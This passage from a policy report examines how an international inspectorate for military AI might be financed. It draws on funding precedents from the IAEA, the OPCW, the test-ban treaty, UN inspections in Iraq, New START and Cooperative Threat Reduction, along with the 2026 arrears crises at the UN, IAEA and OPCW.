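| --- | --- | --- |
| First six months of the interim deal, 2014 | €6 million | €5.5 million |
| Extension of the interim deal to June 2015 | €5.5 million | €4.6 million still to raise |
| 2016, under the full agreement | €9.2 million | All of it |
| 2017–2019, as planned in 2016 | €9.2 million a year | About €4 million a year |
| August 2024 | €9.8 million a year | €4.5 million a year |
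| September 2025 | €10.4 million a year | €4.6 million a year |

The figures for the extension come from a later statement by the IAEA, and those for 2024 from a report by the IAEA (2024).

From 2017 the agency planned to pay €5.2 million a year for its work in Iran from the regular budget. GAO's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016) reported that this money would cover the additional protocol and the inspectors. Donors would pay for the rest. According to Hibbs's *Vigorous Verification in Iran* (2016), the agency made the change because it did not want this work to depend on the whim of individual donors, and because many members were unwilling to donate. Many people assumed that the United States would pay if nobody else did, which made non-proliferation look like the private interest of a few rich powers.

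The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Funding Inspections Under the Iran Deal* put the initial US contribution to monitoring the interim nuclear deal with Iran at about $1.8 million of the $12 million annual cost. That was 15%, well below the US share of the IAEA's regular budget.

Moving the cost to the regular budget added little new money. By Mayhew and Kirsten's figures, the safeguards budget rose by only €4.3 million in 2017, before inflation. If the agency followed its plan for Iran, other safeguards work lost at least €0.9 million. The agency also had to take inspectors from elsewhere, and planned to transfer 18 experienced ones to the Iran office. In mid-2016, Hibbs found that it was about 20 inspectors short worldwide. Inspectors in Iran averaged 110 days a year in the field, compared with 80 for inspectors generally. Officials from some governments suspected that the agency's judgements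 about other countries were already getting worse.

The agency also never finished the move to assessed contributions. The IAEA's *September 2025 Board Report* (2025) shows donors still paying 44% of the cost, about the same share as planned for 2017. Pledges covered the work only until the end of January 2026. By then the inspectors had lost most of their access, because the bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 had forced them to leave the country.

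Governments can therefore pay for a new inspection task within a few months if a handful of them care enough. The sum was modest, close to the $11 million low estimate above for an AI inspectorate. But the IAEA could take on the Iran work for so little money because it already had trained inspectors, equipment and laboratories. GAO reported that officials considered their existing technical resources sufficient. An AI inspectorate would first have to acquire all of these.

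### What carries over to military AI

The IAEA's formula would be easy to copy. If an AI inspectorate cost $149 million a year, the high estimate, the United States would pay about $37 million at the IAEA's base rates and each of the smallest members about $1,500. Almost no government could claim to be unable to pay. The formula does need a large membership, though, because an agreement among ten states would have far fewer countries to share the bill.

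Countries inspected by the IAEA pay for inspections mainly through their membership contributions, with almost no separate charges. In its 2026 budget, the agency expects to recover only €1.5 million under safeguards agreements, less than 1% of the cost of safeguards. The two largest contributors, the United States and China, provide about 45% of the agency's budget. Both have nuclear weapons, and the NPT does not require them to put all their nuclear material under safeguards, so they are paying mainly for inspections of other countries.

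The United States and China would be the most important countries to inspect for military AI. They would be paying for outsiders to look at their own data centres, and each would have to value inspection of the other enough to accept being inspected itself. A country can be both a large contributor and heavily inspected. Japan paid 8.2% of the IAEA's regular budget in 2021, the third-largest share, and in 2016 it was the only country that cost more to inspect than Iran. But Japan does not have nuclear weapons and has promised not to acquire them, so inspections do not expose an arsenal. The United States and China would probably find inspection of military AI much harder to accept than Japan finds nuclear inspection.

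Smaller states might ask why they should pay to inspect a few great powers. At the IAEA, part of the answer is that countries accept inspection and help pay for it, and in return the agency helps them use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and energy. The Vienna Group of Ten, a group of NPT members, describes checks against proliferation as the necessary basis for this cooperation. In 2026 the agency expects to have €129.1 million for technical cooperation projects and will spend another €31.1 million from its regular budget on managing them. The total is nearly as much as it charges members for safeguards.

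Members must pay for safeguards, but most of the money for projects, the other side of the bargain, comes from the voluntary Technical Cooperation Fund. The agency gives each member a target based on its assessed share, and the targets for 2027 add up to €98 million. Since 1997 it has also considered whether a country has met its target when deciding how much help to give it. The method works reasonably well, since the budget is based on 94% of the target money arriving. Even so, the Group of 77 complains that resources for technical cooperation are not "sufficient, assured and predictable". In September 2026, WAM's *World is moving with great optimism towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked governments for predictable funding for the same purpose.

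A similar offer would be weaker for AI because many poor countries can already buy civilian AI services or download models, whereas few could set up radiotherapy services without outside help. Training and access to computing power might still persuade smaller states to join and pay their dues, but would do little to persuade the United States or China to let inspectors in, because neither needs the help.

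An AI inspectorate would do well to copy the IAEA's rule on inspectors' pay from the start. It could pay its inspectors from assessed contributions and let donors finance research and training. It would also need a reserve that members had already paid into, so that it could respond to a sudden request without first asking for donations or taking inspectors off other work. A formula for raising the budget with inflation would not guarantee increases, because members could decide not to use it. The IAEA has had such a formula since 2018, but its members decided not to use it for 2026 and 2027.

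## How have other arms-control agreements paid for inspection?

The arrangement between Washington and Moscow is probably the most workable near-term precedent for military AI. Each government paid for its own inspectors and satellites, so the arrangement needed only two willing states and no common budget. The Chemical Weapons Convention billed the states that had the weapons, which sounds fairer, but their payments covered only a small part of the cost. Other agreements have relied on dues from all signatories, donations, oil revenue from the inspected country, or a rival's defence budget.

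| Arrangement | Who paid | How much | Who controlled the money | Did it last? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | All members, plus a charge on states with chemical weapons | €80.0 million in dues and €0.25 million in charges in 2026 | The members' conference | Yes, though the charges have almost disappeared |
| Chemical weapons in Syria | Donors | More than €48 million for destruction in 2013–2014; €64.3 million in a later fund | The inspectorate, for purposes agreed with donors | Since 2013, through repeated appeals |
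| Test-ban treaty | All signatories | About $130 million a year | The signatories' commission | Yes, for almost 30 years |
| UN inspections in Iraq | Iraq | 0.8% of its oil sales under UN control | The UN | From 1996 until the 2003 war |
| New START | Each side | No common budget | Each government | Inspections ran from 2011 to 2020 |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | Mainly the United States | $400 million at first, several billion dollars in all | Congress and the Pentagon | About 20 years in Russia |

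### Charging the states that have the weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members that have them to destroy them under inspection. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members' dues provide most of their funding. The dues follow the UN scale, adjusted for differences in membership (OPCW 2025), much as at the IAEA.

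The convention adds a possessor-pays rule. Under OPCW's *Article IV*, which covers weapons stocks, each state pays to destroy its own chemical weapons. It also pays for verification of their storage and destruction, unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides otherwise. If states already inspect each other under a separate agreement, the council can limit the OPCW to supplementary checks, with all members sharing the cost on the UN scale. Article V applies the same possessor-pays rule to the factories that made the weapons.

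India, Russia, South Korea and the United States were the four countries that declared stocks at the start. They had nearly 70,000 metric tons of chemical agents between them, and all but about 1,600 tons belonged to Russia and the United States, so those two governments owed most of the bill under the rule. *From Paper to Reality* (Kelle, 2007) describes how they spent more than a year disputing what an inspector's salary was. Other members worried that Russia would refuse to reimburse salaries and pay only the "operational" costs of inspection, a distinction that a Soviet negotiator had introduced in 1988.

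The compromise set an inspector's daily rate at the annual base salary divided by 365. Rival proposals divided the salary by the number of days an inspector actually works, which gives a higher rate. For an inspector on €73,000 a year, the adopted formula gives €200 a day, while dividing by 220 working days would give €332. The possessor states so saved about 40% on each day they were charged for, and the other members helped cover the difference through their dues. In return, possessors agreed to pay for some planning and report-writing, charged as ten extra inspector-days for an inspection of a storage or production site and eight for a destruction plant.

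Kelle calls the sums at stake almost negligible compared with the cost of destroying the weapons. This suggests that great powers may object to paying an inspection charge even when it is small.

States that possessed chemical weapons also paid the OPCW late. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002) reports that the organisation budgeted for $23.5 million in reimbursements from these states for 1997 to 2001 but invoiced only $15.1 million. By the end of 1998 it had collected $229,545, or 4% of what it had invoiced by then. Most of the money eventually arrived, and the total collected had reached $13.5 million by June 2002.

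Bad faith explains only part of the delay in reimbursing the OPCW. The American and Russian governments had trouble finding a budget to pay from and getting the money appropriated. The OPCW sent some invoices late and got others wrong. It also had to base its income forecasts on the possessors' own destruction plans, which according to the US State Department overstated the coming activity by 30% or more. When a destruction plant opened late, the OPCW had fewer inspections to charge for but still had to pay its inspectors. Missing reimbursements, unpaid dues and underestimated staff costs left it short of money, and it carried out 200 of the 293 inspections it had planned for 2001.

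The charge to possessors shrank, largely because they destroyed their weapons. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in 2023. In its 2008 budget, the OPCW expected €5.9 million from possessors, equal to about 16% of its verification spending. The expected amount fell to €3.0 million by 2012, and OPCW (2025) puts it at €247,835 for 2026, less than 1% of verification spending. The OPCW still plans 210 inspections of the chemical industry in 2026 and 241 in 2027. The possessor-pays rule does not apply to these, so all members pay for them through their dues, including members with hardly any chemical industry.

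### When the possessor cannot pay

Syria joined the convention in 2013, during a civil war and under threat of American air strikes, and told the OPCW that it could not afford to destroy its chemical weapons. The Executive Council wanted them destroyed by mid-2014, but according to OPCW (2013), dues already paid could not cover work on that scale at that speed. The Executive Council called for voluntary contributions in a decision annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2118 (2013)*, and declared that the case set no precedent.

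Donors responded quickly. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission (2014), which oversaw the operation, listed three trust funds that had together received about $83 million by the end of July 2014. The largest, for destroying the chemicals outside Syria, had received €48.3 million. Japan gave €13.3 million of this, the European Union €11.4 million and Canada €6.5 million. The UN also requested $11.8 million for the joint mission's work in the first half of 2014.

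Countries provided some of the most valuable help directly rather than through a fund. Denmark and Norway sent cargo ships and naval escorts, and China, Russia and Britain also sent escorts. The United States gave nothing to the destruction fund but supplied a ship, the *Cape Ray*, that neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea. Governments could cooperate on a task with a clear end even if they would not have trusted one another with the money.

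The cost fell on a fairly small group. *Getting by with a little help from my friends* (2014), a February post on the Arms Control Law blog, noted that no Arab, African or Latin American state had contributed by then. India was the only donor among the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which regularly calls for disarmament. The group has since widened a little. OPCW (2026) lists 34 countries, including Chile and the Philippines, and the European Union as contributors to a later fund for its Syria missions.

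That later fund exists because Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete, so the work did not end in 2014. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors look for what was left. In October 2025, OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) asked members to give Syria equipment, training and money to find and destroy the remnants. According to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026), Syria's UN envoy told the Security Council that the country had begun destroying chemical weapon materials in 2026.

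For 2026 the OPCW has €15.8 million for its work in Syria, including pledges, and it needs another €12.5 million for 2027. In November 2025 its members put some of the organisation's own money into the mission for the first time through a special fund, but only €438,498, left over from an earlier budget. They declared that the fund set no precedent. After thirteen years of exceptional measures, donors still pay for most of a core verification task. *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reported that missing American dues may force the OPCW to pause its deployments to Syria.

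### Paying dues under a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The signatories nevertheless pay for most of the verification system. In November 1996 they set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna by resolution and divided its costs among all of them using the UN scale of assessments, adjusted for membership. A country starts paying when it signs, even if it never ratifies.

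The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization has had recent budgets of about $130 million a year. Most of the money goes to a planned network of 337 facilities that detect explosions through vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles. About nine-tenths of them are working. Under the treaty, the common budget covers the main stations, while host countries pay to run the auxiliary seismic stations, many of which they had already built to study earthquakes. A state that pays to build or upgrade a station can have its dues for a year reduced by up to half.

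The network has lasted for almost 30 years and detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. States keep paying partly because every signatory receives the data, including countries that could not afford a global network of their own. The data are also useful for tsunami warnings.

The commission does not fully control the stations it pays for, because host countries operate them. Several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data after an explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, so for now the signatories are paying for the sensors but can only rehearse inspections.

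### Taking the money from the inspected country's oil

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Resolution 699, adopted that June, made Iraq liable for the full cost of the work. Iraq rejected the council's terms for selling oil, so at first there was no Iraqi money to collect. The inspectors relied on donations, frozen Iraqi assets and staff still paid by their own governments.

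Funding for weapons inspections in Iraq became regular only with the oil-for-food programme, which the UN Security Council created in 1995 and which began in December 1996. Iraq could sell oil, but buyers paid into an account that the UN controlled. Most of the money bought food, medicine and other civilian goods, a large share compensated victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and 0.8% went to the weapons inspectors. Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil under the programme by 2003, so 0.8% comes to roughly $500 million.

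Iraq could not reduce the inspectors' share, though it could interrupt the funding by stopping its exports, as it did for a month in April 2002. It could also keep the inspectors out. They were absent from December 1998 until November 2002, but money for inspections continued to come in. The inspectors left again just before the American-led invasion of March 2003, and in 2007 the Security Council closed the inspectorate and returned its unspent funds to Iraq.

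The oil money made the inspectors more independent. The first inspectorate, UNSCOM, had saved money by borrowing most of its experts from governments for free, but this hurt its credibility badly. In 1999 newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM as cover for spying on the Iraqi leadership. When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM that December, it required the new staff to be international civil servants, whom the UN could pay with the oil money.

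### Each side pays its own way

The New START treaty, which entered into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each from 2018. It allowed each country up to 18 short-notice inspections a year at the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases. The treaty created no inspectorate and required no dues. In general, the inspecting country trained and paid its team and flew it to an agreed airport, and the host provided transport, food, lodging and escorts from there. Because both countries had the same number of inspections, the costs roughly balanced and neither had to bill the other.

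Under New START, the host also bore the less visible costs of preparing bases, training escorts and interrupting normal operations. For the United States, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, supplied both the inspectors and the escorts. The money was spread across defence budgets, so the treaty has no budget of its own that could be used to estimate the cost of an AI agreement.

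Both countries also watched each other with satellites and other intelligence equipment, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. Article X of New START forbade either side to interfere with these or to hide weapons from them. Satellites cost far more than a few inspection teams, but both governments wanted them for other purposes. The inspectors could therefore concentrate on what satellites cannot detect, such as the number of warheads on a missile.

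The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before the pandemic halted them in March 2020, and inspections never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The inspections did not end over money, so a better formula for sharing costs would not have saved them.

### Paying a rival to disarm

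As the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The programme, called Cooperative Threat Reduction, spent several billion dollars over the next two decades. It paid for cutting up missiles, bombers and submarines and for guarding and storing nuclear material, and it helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the nuclear weapons they had inherited. Russia dismantled its warheads itself, without American observers.

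Most Americans involved saw the aid as self-interested, because they feared that unpaid guards or scientists would sell nuclear material. Russian officials had their own reasons to fear losing it, but Russia had almost no money, so the United States paid.

Congress attached conditions to the aid, the Pentagon gave much of the work to American contractors, and American officials had the right to check how Russia used the equipment. Kelle reports that Russia revised its plan for destroying chemical weapons in 2001, in part to meet Congress's terms for resuming contributions. The possessor-pays rule made Russia responsible for the cost of that destruction but did not bar other countries from helping, and members of the G8, a group of large economies, also helped.

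Control over the money did not guarantee good results. The Pentagon spent about $95 million on a plant in Siberia to dispose of missile fuel, and then learned that Russia had already used the fuel to launch satellites. The agreement between them had not required Russia to deliver any fuel.

As Russia grew richer, it needed the help less and increasingly disliked the intrusion. In 2012 it announced that it would not renew the programme's underlying agreement, which expired the following year. Narrower cooperation continued until Russia ended most of it after annexing Crimea in 2014. The programme still operates in other countries.

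### Which of these could pay for inspecting military AI?

Iraq's method would not work for military AI. It depended on a military defeat, sanctions and a commodity that the UN could intercept at the border. The Security Council could not impose anything similar on the United States, China or Russia, because each has a veto.

A possessor-pays rule works only if states agree on who possesses what. That is easier for nerve agent, which a government can weigh and has little use for except as a weapon. With AI, an army might rent computing power from a foreign company whose chips are in a third country and are also used for civilian work. Any of the three countries could argue that another should pay.

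Negotiators could avoid part of this argument by charging for each data centre that a state declares, whatever runs there. In the high estimate above for an AI inspectorate, each site adds just under $1 million a year. Charging declaring states that amount would raise about $58 million from 60 sites, or 39% of the $149 million budget. All members would still have to share the other 61%, which pays for analysts, tools and a neutral data centre that the inspectorate would need even if it visited few sites.

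A charge per site also gives states a financial reason to declare fewer sites than they have. At $1 million per site, this should hardly matter to a government that spends billions on a large data centre, but the quarrel over inspectors' salaries suggests that the same governments would still bargain hard over the formula. The chemical charges shrank as states destroyed their stocks, but armed forces plan to keep their AI, so this charge would be permanent. That would give the inspectorate a lasting income but probably make agreement less likely.

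The test-ban method would suit the early work better. Governments that signed an AI treaty could start paying modest dues at once, and the money could go to developing inspection tools or running a database of incidents while parliaments debated ratification. Governments could then examine working tools before committing to inspections. But the method cannot supply a global sensor network for AI, because AI produces no signal comparable to the tremor from a nuclear explosion, which other countries can detect without the cooperation of the government responsible. To find out what a data centre is computing, inspectors mostly need equipment inside it, and so need the host's consent.

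A country is likely to pay for a rival's safeguards only if both fear the same danger and, in practice, the rival is short of money. The United States and China may both fear that someone will steal a dangerous military model or that an automated warning system will fail. But China can afford to deal with these risks itself, and Congress would be unlikely to pay the Chinese armed forces to do it. Each side would also suspect a back door in any equipment the other supplied. More plausibly, the two governments could jointly pay for open designs that each can build and examine for itself.

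Bilateral cost-sharing has fewer requirements. The United States and China could each pay their own inspectors, host the same number of visits and leave everyone else out of the budget. The sums would be small for both. The two countries would have to rely more on inspection than Washington and Moscow did, because satellites can photograph a data centre and its power supply but cannot show what software runs there. They also have no experience of inspecting each other's forces, whereas American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile bases in 1988. Other countries would have to accept whatever the two chose to tell them, and one political crisis could end the arrangement.

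A wider treaty could accommodate a bilateral inspection deal by copying the Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for states that inspect each other. Two great powers could then pay for most of the checking between themselves, while a small international team, funded by all members, confirmed that they were doing it. The exception has been little tested in practice. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a bilateral agreement on destroying chemical weapons in 1990, but it never entered into force.

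## What happens when the largest contributors do not pay?

When its largest contributors stop paying, an organisation first spends its reserve, then postpones bills and trips, and finally halts some of its work. The UN, the IAEA and the OPCW each went through at least part of this sequence in 2026. The United States was behind on its payments to all three, and China was late in paying the UN and the IAEA. None of the three has a penalty that works quickly, so an AI inspectorate that copied their rules would be just as vulnerable to non-payment.

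### The UN's regular budget

Members owed the UN's regular budget $760 million at the end of 2024. Eleven months later they had paid off only $51 million of that and owed another $877 million for 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. At the end of 2025 members owed a record $1.57 billion, although more than 150 of the 193 had paid in full.

In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned ambassadors of "imminent financial collapse". Macao News' *The UN is on the verge of financial collapse* (2026) put the American debt to the UN's regular budget at $2.19 billion. This was more than all members together had owed a few weeks earlier, because it included the United States' new annual bill of about $760 million, which had just fallen due.

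A budget rule made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to return unspent money to its members, usually as a credit against later dues. If the UN had a budget of $100 but received only $78, and so spent only $78, the rule treated the other $22 as unspent and members got a credit for money that had never arrived. On 30 June the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial. Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) found that severe problems remained. This is not surprising, because the change helps the UN keep cash but does not make members pay.

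Before the rule changed, a senior official told the Assembly's budget committee that the UN's cash would last until mid-August, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time*. By 1 July, spending cuts had made it last until the end of August. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the yearly gathering of world leaders in September would go ahead "by scrounging around and stopping other payments", according to The Straits Times' *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026).

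In September the United States paid $725 million to the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping, and China paid $641.4 million, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). The controller had said in July that China owed about $430 million, so the Chinese figure may include earlier instalments. On 30 September members still owed the regular budget $1.46 billion, compared with $1.87 billion a year before. The United States owed $1.31 billion of that, plus $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which summarises a Congressional Research Service report. The US government maintains that it owes significantly less.

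The UN had already cut its 2026 budget by about 7%, to $3.45 billion, and abolished some 2,900 posts. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that a smaller budget cannot fix nonpayment. The size of the cut supports this, since it saved roughly $260 million, about a third of what the United States owes for a single year.

### The nuclear and chemical inspectors

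At the end of 2025, IAEA members owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's assessment. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) called the increase in arrears unprecedented. In June 2026 the director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) noted that more than half of the members, including some of the largest, had not yet paid.

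The $250 million figure in coverage of this crisis is roughly what the United States and China together are supposed to pay each year, or 45% of the budget, not the amount they had failed to pay. The agency was still operating in September, so either some money came in over the summer or officials postponed enough bills to keep it running. Figures for what either country paid do not seem to be public.

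The IAEA had faced a similar problem three years earlier, in September 2023, when members owed it more than €200 million. Grossi said that in a month there would be no money for salaries "or for the lights". World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reported that the United States had let the agency use some money "in a creative way" to get through that month. Grossi could recall only one earlier comparable episode, in 1995.

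The OPCW's crisis is the most recent and, for inspections, the most serious. On 23 November 2026, its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the €83 million budget was missing (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). A chemical weapons expert told Reuters that the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million bill by October (report carried by The Times of Israel). The remaining €13.6 million would be about two-thirds of the shortfall, so other members were also behind.

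The OPCW had already used up its €8 million reserve, enough for about five weeks of spending. Dallafior asked every division to pause operational work from 1 December and review its plans for 2027, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). On 24 November a State Department spokesperson declined to comment on specific payments but said the United States valued both the OPCW's mission and the efficient use of its budget (HeadTopics carried the reply in Japanese).

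Donors could not fill the gap. Germany gave €1.4 million in November and Spain €350,000, but both gifts went to trust funds for purposes such as training and the Syria missions. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad (2026) reported that the shortage threatened travel, logistics, security and equipment for inspectors, including those working in Syria and on investigations in Ukraine.

When contributions fall short, an inspectorate still has to pay its permanent staff, so it saves money by sending them out less, as the OPCW did in 2001. A military AI inspectorate would face the same choice. In the high estimate of $149 million a year, a 22% contributor would owe about $33 million, almost exactly what the inspectorate would spend on travel and equipment. Without that money, the inspectorate could still have inspectors on staff but be unable to send them out or equip them.

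### Meetings that need the cash first

The CCW, where governments are discussing autonomous weapons, has even less protection against non-payment. According to UNODA's *Financial Matters*, the CCW and the conventions on biological weapons, landmines and cluster munitions receive nothing from the UN regular budget. Participating countries share the cost of each convention's meetings, using the UN scale of assessments adjusted for membership.

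The UN provides the rooms, interpreters and translated documents for treaty meetings, but requires payment in advance. When money is short, an agency such as the IAEA can delay a purchase or leave a post vacant. A convention that exists mainly as a series of meetings has little else to cut, so its members must shorten a meeting or cancel it. In 2017, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons did not have the funds for the first meeting of its new group of experts on autonomous weapons, due that August, and the group began its work in November instead. The following year, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a small reserve for their own meetings and asked for voluntary contributions to fill it.

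In 2026 the CCW had enough cash to hold its ten days of expert meetings and its review conference. UNODA's online dashboard shows what each country has paid to each of the four conventions, so unpaid debts are easy to see. But publicity does not always make countries pay. The NPT's review meetings are financed in much the same way, and in July 2023 the United Nations (2023) was still listing debts from 1995.

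Neglect is probably a larger danger to the autonomous weapons talks than deliberate nonpayment, because the CCW can lose a week of talks over a debt that is trivial for a finance ministry. A country could in principle obstruct the talks by withholding payment, but it would hardly need to, since the CCW's consensus rule already lets it block any decision.

### Late, unable or unwilling

Unpaid dues look much the same in an organisation's accounts whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on the reason. China mostly pays late. On 31 May 2026 it owed the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) $57 million and €40 million, all for the current year, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). The United States had paid nothing for 2026 and also owed $90 million and €58 million for earlier years. China's habit of paying in instalments can still cause a crisis if salaries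 are due before the money arrives.

Some governments have trouble paying. Venezuela, whose economy has shrunk drastically, owed the UN $38 million in January 2026 and had lost its vote in the General Assembly. The UN Charter lets the Assembly restore the vote of a country that cannot pay for reasons beyond its control.

Other countries withhold money to change what an organisation does. Russia has said it will withhold part of its OPCW dues because of a body it regards as an American creation, according to a report on the Russian platform MirTesen. The body is probably the team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. A government that does this treats its assessed contribution as if it were earmarked.

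The American reasons are broader. In January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, nearly half of them at the UN, on the grounds that they "undermine America's independence and waste taxpayer dollars on ineffective or hostile agendas" (The Spokesman-Review, *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*, 2026). In September Trump told the General Assembly that the cuts had saved over $1 billion, according to the White House account quoted in Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026).

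Part of the American peacekeeping debt comes from a 1994 law that capped the US share at 25%. The UN currently charges 26.15%, and on a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, the difference is about $59 million a year. But the debt rose from about $2.4 billion in January 2026 to $2.95 billion in September, so the cap explains only a little of the recent growth.

The United States also objects to international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. Nothing suggests that AI played a part in the unpaid dues, but an AI inspectorate would have to overcome US objections both to the cost of international bodies and to their having any authority over AI.

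The United States may limit an agency's funding even when it considers the agency's work useful. The State Department has described two leading non-proliferation agencies as directly advancing American security and economic interests, yet it reportedly limited their funding too (Stricker, 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*).

Some officials are sympathetic to the American position. In August 2026 Grossi, then a candidate for UN secretary-general, said that dues were an obligation but that withholding them was not illogical for a country that pays 22–25% and dislikes where the institution is going. In TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*, he adds that the other large Western contributors privately agree with much of this, and that none has offered to pay the American share. In a Korea Times column, however, Carlson and Tilemann call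 the American and Chinese delays at the IAEA "bullying behaviour" that could distort the agency's priorities.

Withholding payment can work. In 1999 Congress offered to pay $926 million of old UN debts if the organisation met a list of conditions, including a smaller American share. The next year the General Assembly lowered the ceiling on any member's share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%. The effect of withholding in 2025 and 2026 is less clear. The UN did shrink its budget, and the American delegate praised the result and asked for "ambitious and tangible reform proposals" in the next two budgets. But the UN was short of cash and would have had to cut something anyway.

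### Penalties for not paying

A UN member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its debt equals what it was charged for the previous two full years. The IAEA has a similar rule, and Carlson and Tilemann think it has deterred long defaults there. The rule does nothing about short defaults, so a country charged 25% of the budget can owe almost half of the agency's annual budget before it loses its vote.

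The threshold may have influenced the United States in 2026. The UN's budgets and rates imply that it charged the United States roughly $4.5 billion for 2025 and 2026 together, including peacekeeping. On 30 September the United States owed $4.26 billion, just below that amount. It would have owed about $5.1 billion if it had not paid $827 million that month. Wanting to keep its vote in the Assembly could explain the timing and size of the payment, though this is a guess. The United States would keep its veto in the Security Council even if it lost that vote.

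Interest is another possible penalty. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) charges 3% a year from the fourth month of the financial year and 6% from the seventh. By the end of 2025, it had calculated 2.3 million Swiss francs of interest on arrears. At those rates, a country that owed an AI inspectorate $33 million and paid nothing all year would be charged about $1.2 million. That might persuade a finance ministry to pay in March instead of September, but a government that has decided not to pay would refuse to pay the interest too.

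An AI treaty could withhold inspection reports from any member six months behind on its contributions until it paid. If the United States and China joined mainly to learn about each other's data centres, this would be a heavier penalty than losing a vote. The treaty could also let other members suspend inspections of their own sites. These rules would deter a government that wanted the information. A government that wanted the inspections to end would get that result, but it could also get it without the rules by withholding money from the inspectorate. The rules would at least let the other members stop admitting inspectors while the debtor avoided them.

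### How long a reserve lasts

A working capital fund is a reserve that covers spending until dues arrive. The UN had no liquidity reserves left at the start of 2026. The IAEA's secretariat has proposed raising its fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or one month of spending. The European Union supports this, and members are to discuss the details in 2027.

Suppose an AI inspectorate with a budget of $148.8 million has a reserve of that size. It spends $12.4 million a month, so the reserve is also $12.4 million. A 22% contributor, which owes $32.7 million, pays nothing. The result depends on when everyone else pays:

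| What the other members do | Cash runs out with no reserve | Cash runs out with a one-month reserve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pay in full on 1 January | 11 October | 11 November |
| All pay in equal monthly instalments | January | May |
| One with a 20% share waits until autumn, and the rest pay on 1 January | End of July | End of August |

In the first row, the other members provide 78% of the budget, which lasts 0.78 × 12 = 9.4 months, and the reserve adds one more month. In the second, the inspectorate is short by 22% of its spending every month, so the one-month reserve lasts 1 ÷ 0.22 = 4.5 months. The third row resembles 2026, when both the UN and the IAEA at one point expected to run out of money in mid-August. The match is approximate because real organisations also cut spending and receive part-payments.

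A one-month reserve protects an inspectorate fairly well against one large contributor that pays a few months late, but it would not cover even one year of refusal to pay. To last two years, the point at which the debtor would normally lose its vote, the reserve would have to hold 44% of the annual budget, or about $65 million. Members would then have to refill it, and they may resent paying for another contributor's default.

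### Smaller shares, early payment and endowments

A lower ceiling on any one country's share would make each default less damaging. In 1985 the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme suggested that no country should pay more than about 10% of the UN's budget. With that ceiling, the inspectorate in the first row of the table would not run out of money until late December. But the United States and China together now pay about 42% of the UN regular budget. If each paid 10%, every other country's dues would rise by 38%. Other governments might accept that for a $149 million inspectorate, though they would be subsidising the two richest military powers.

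Early payment has a better chance, at least while relations are good. A treaty could require each member to deposit two years' dues when it joins and then keep paying annually. A 22% contributor would deposit about $65 million, the same as the large reserve above, but the country that creates the risk would pay for it. If that country stopped paying, the inspectorate would have two years to find other money or shrink gradually. However, Congress normally approves money year by year, and its members may not like giving up a source of pressure. The deposit would have to be a condition of joining, because a government has little reason to agree to one later.

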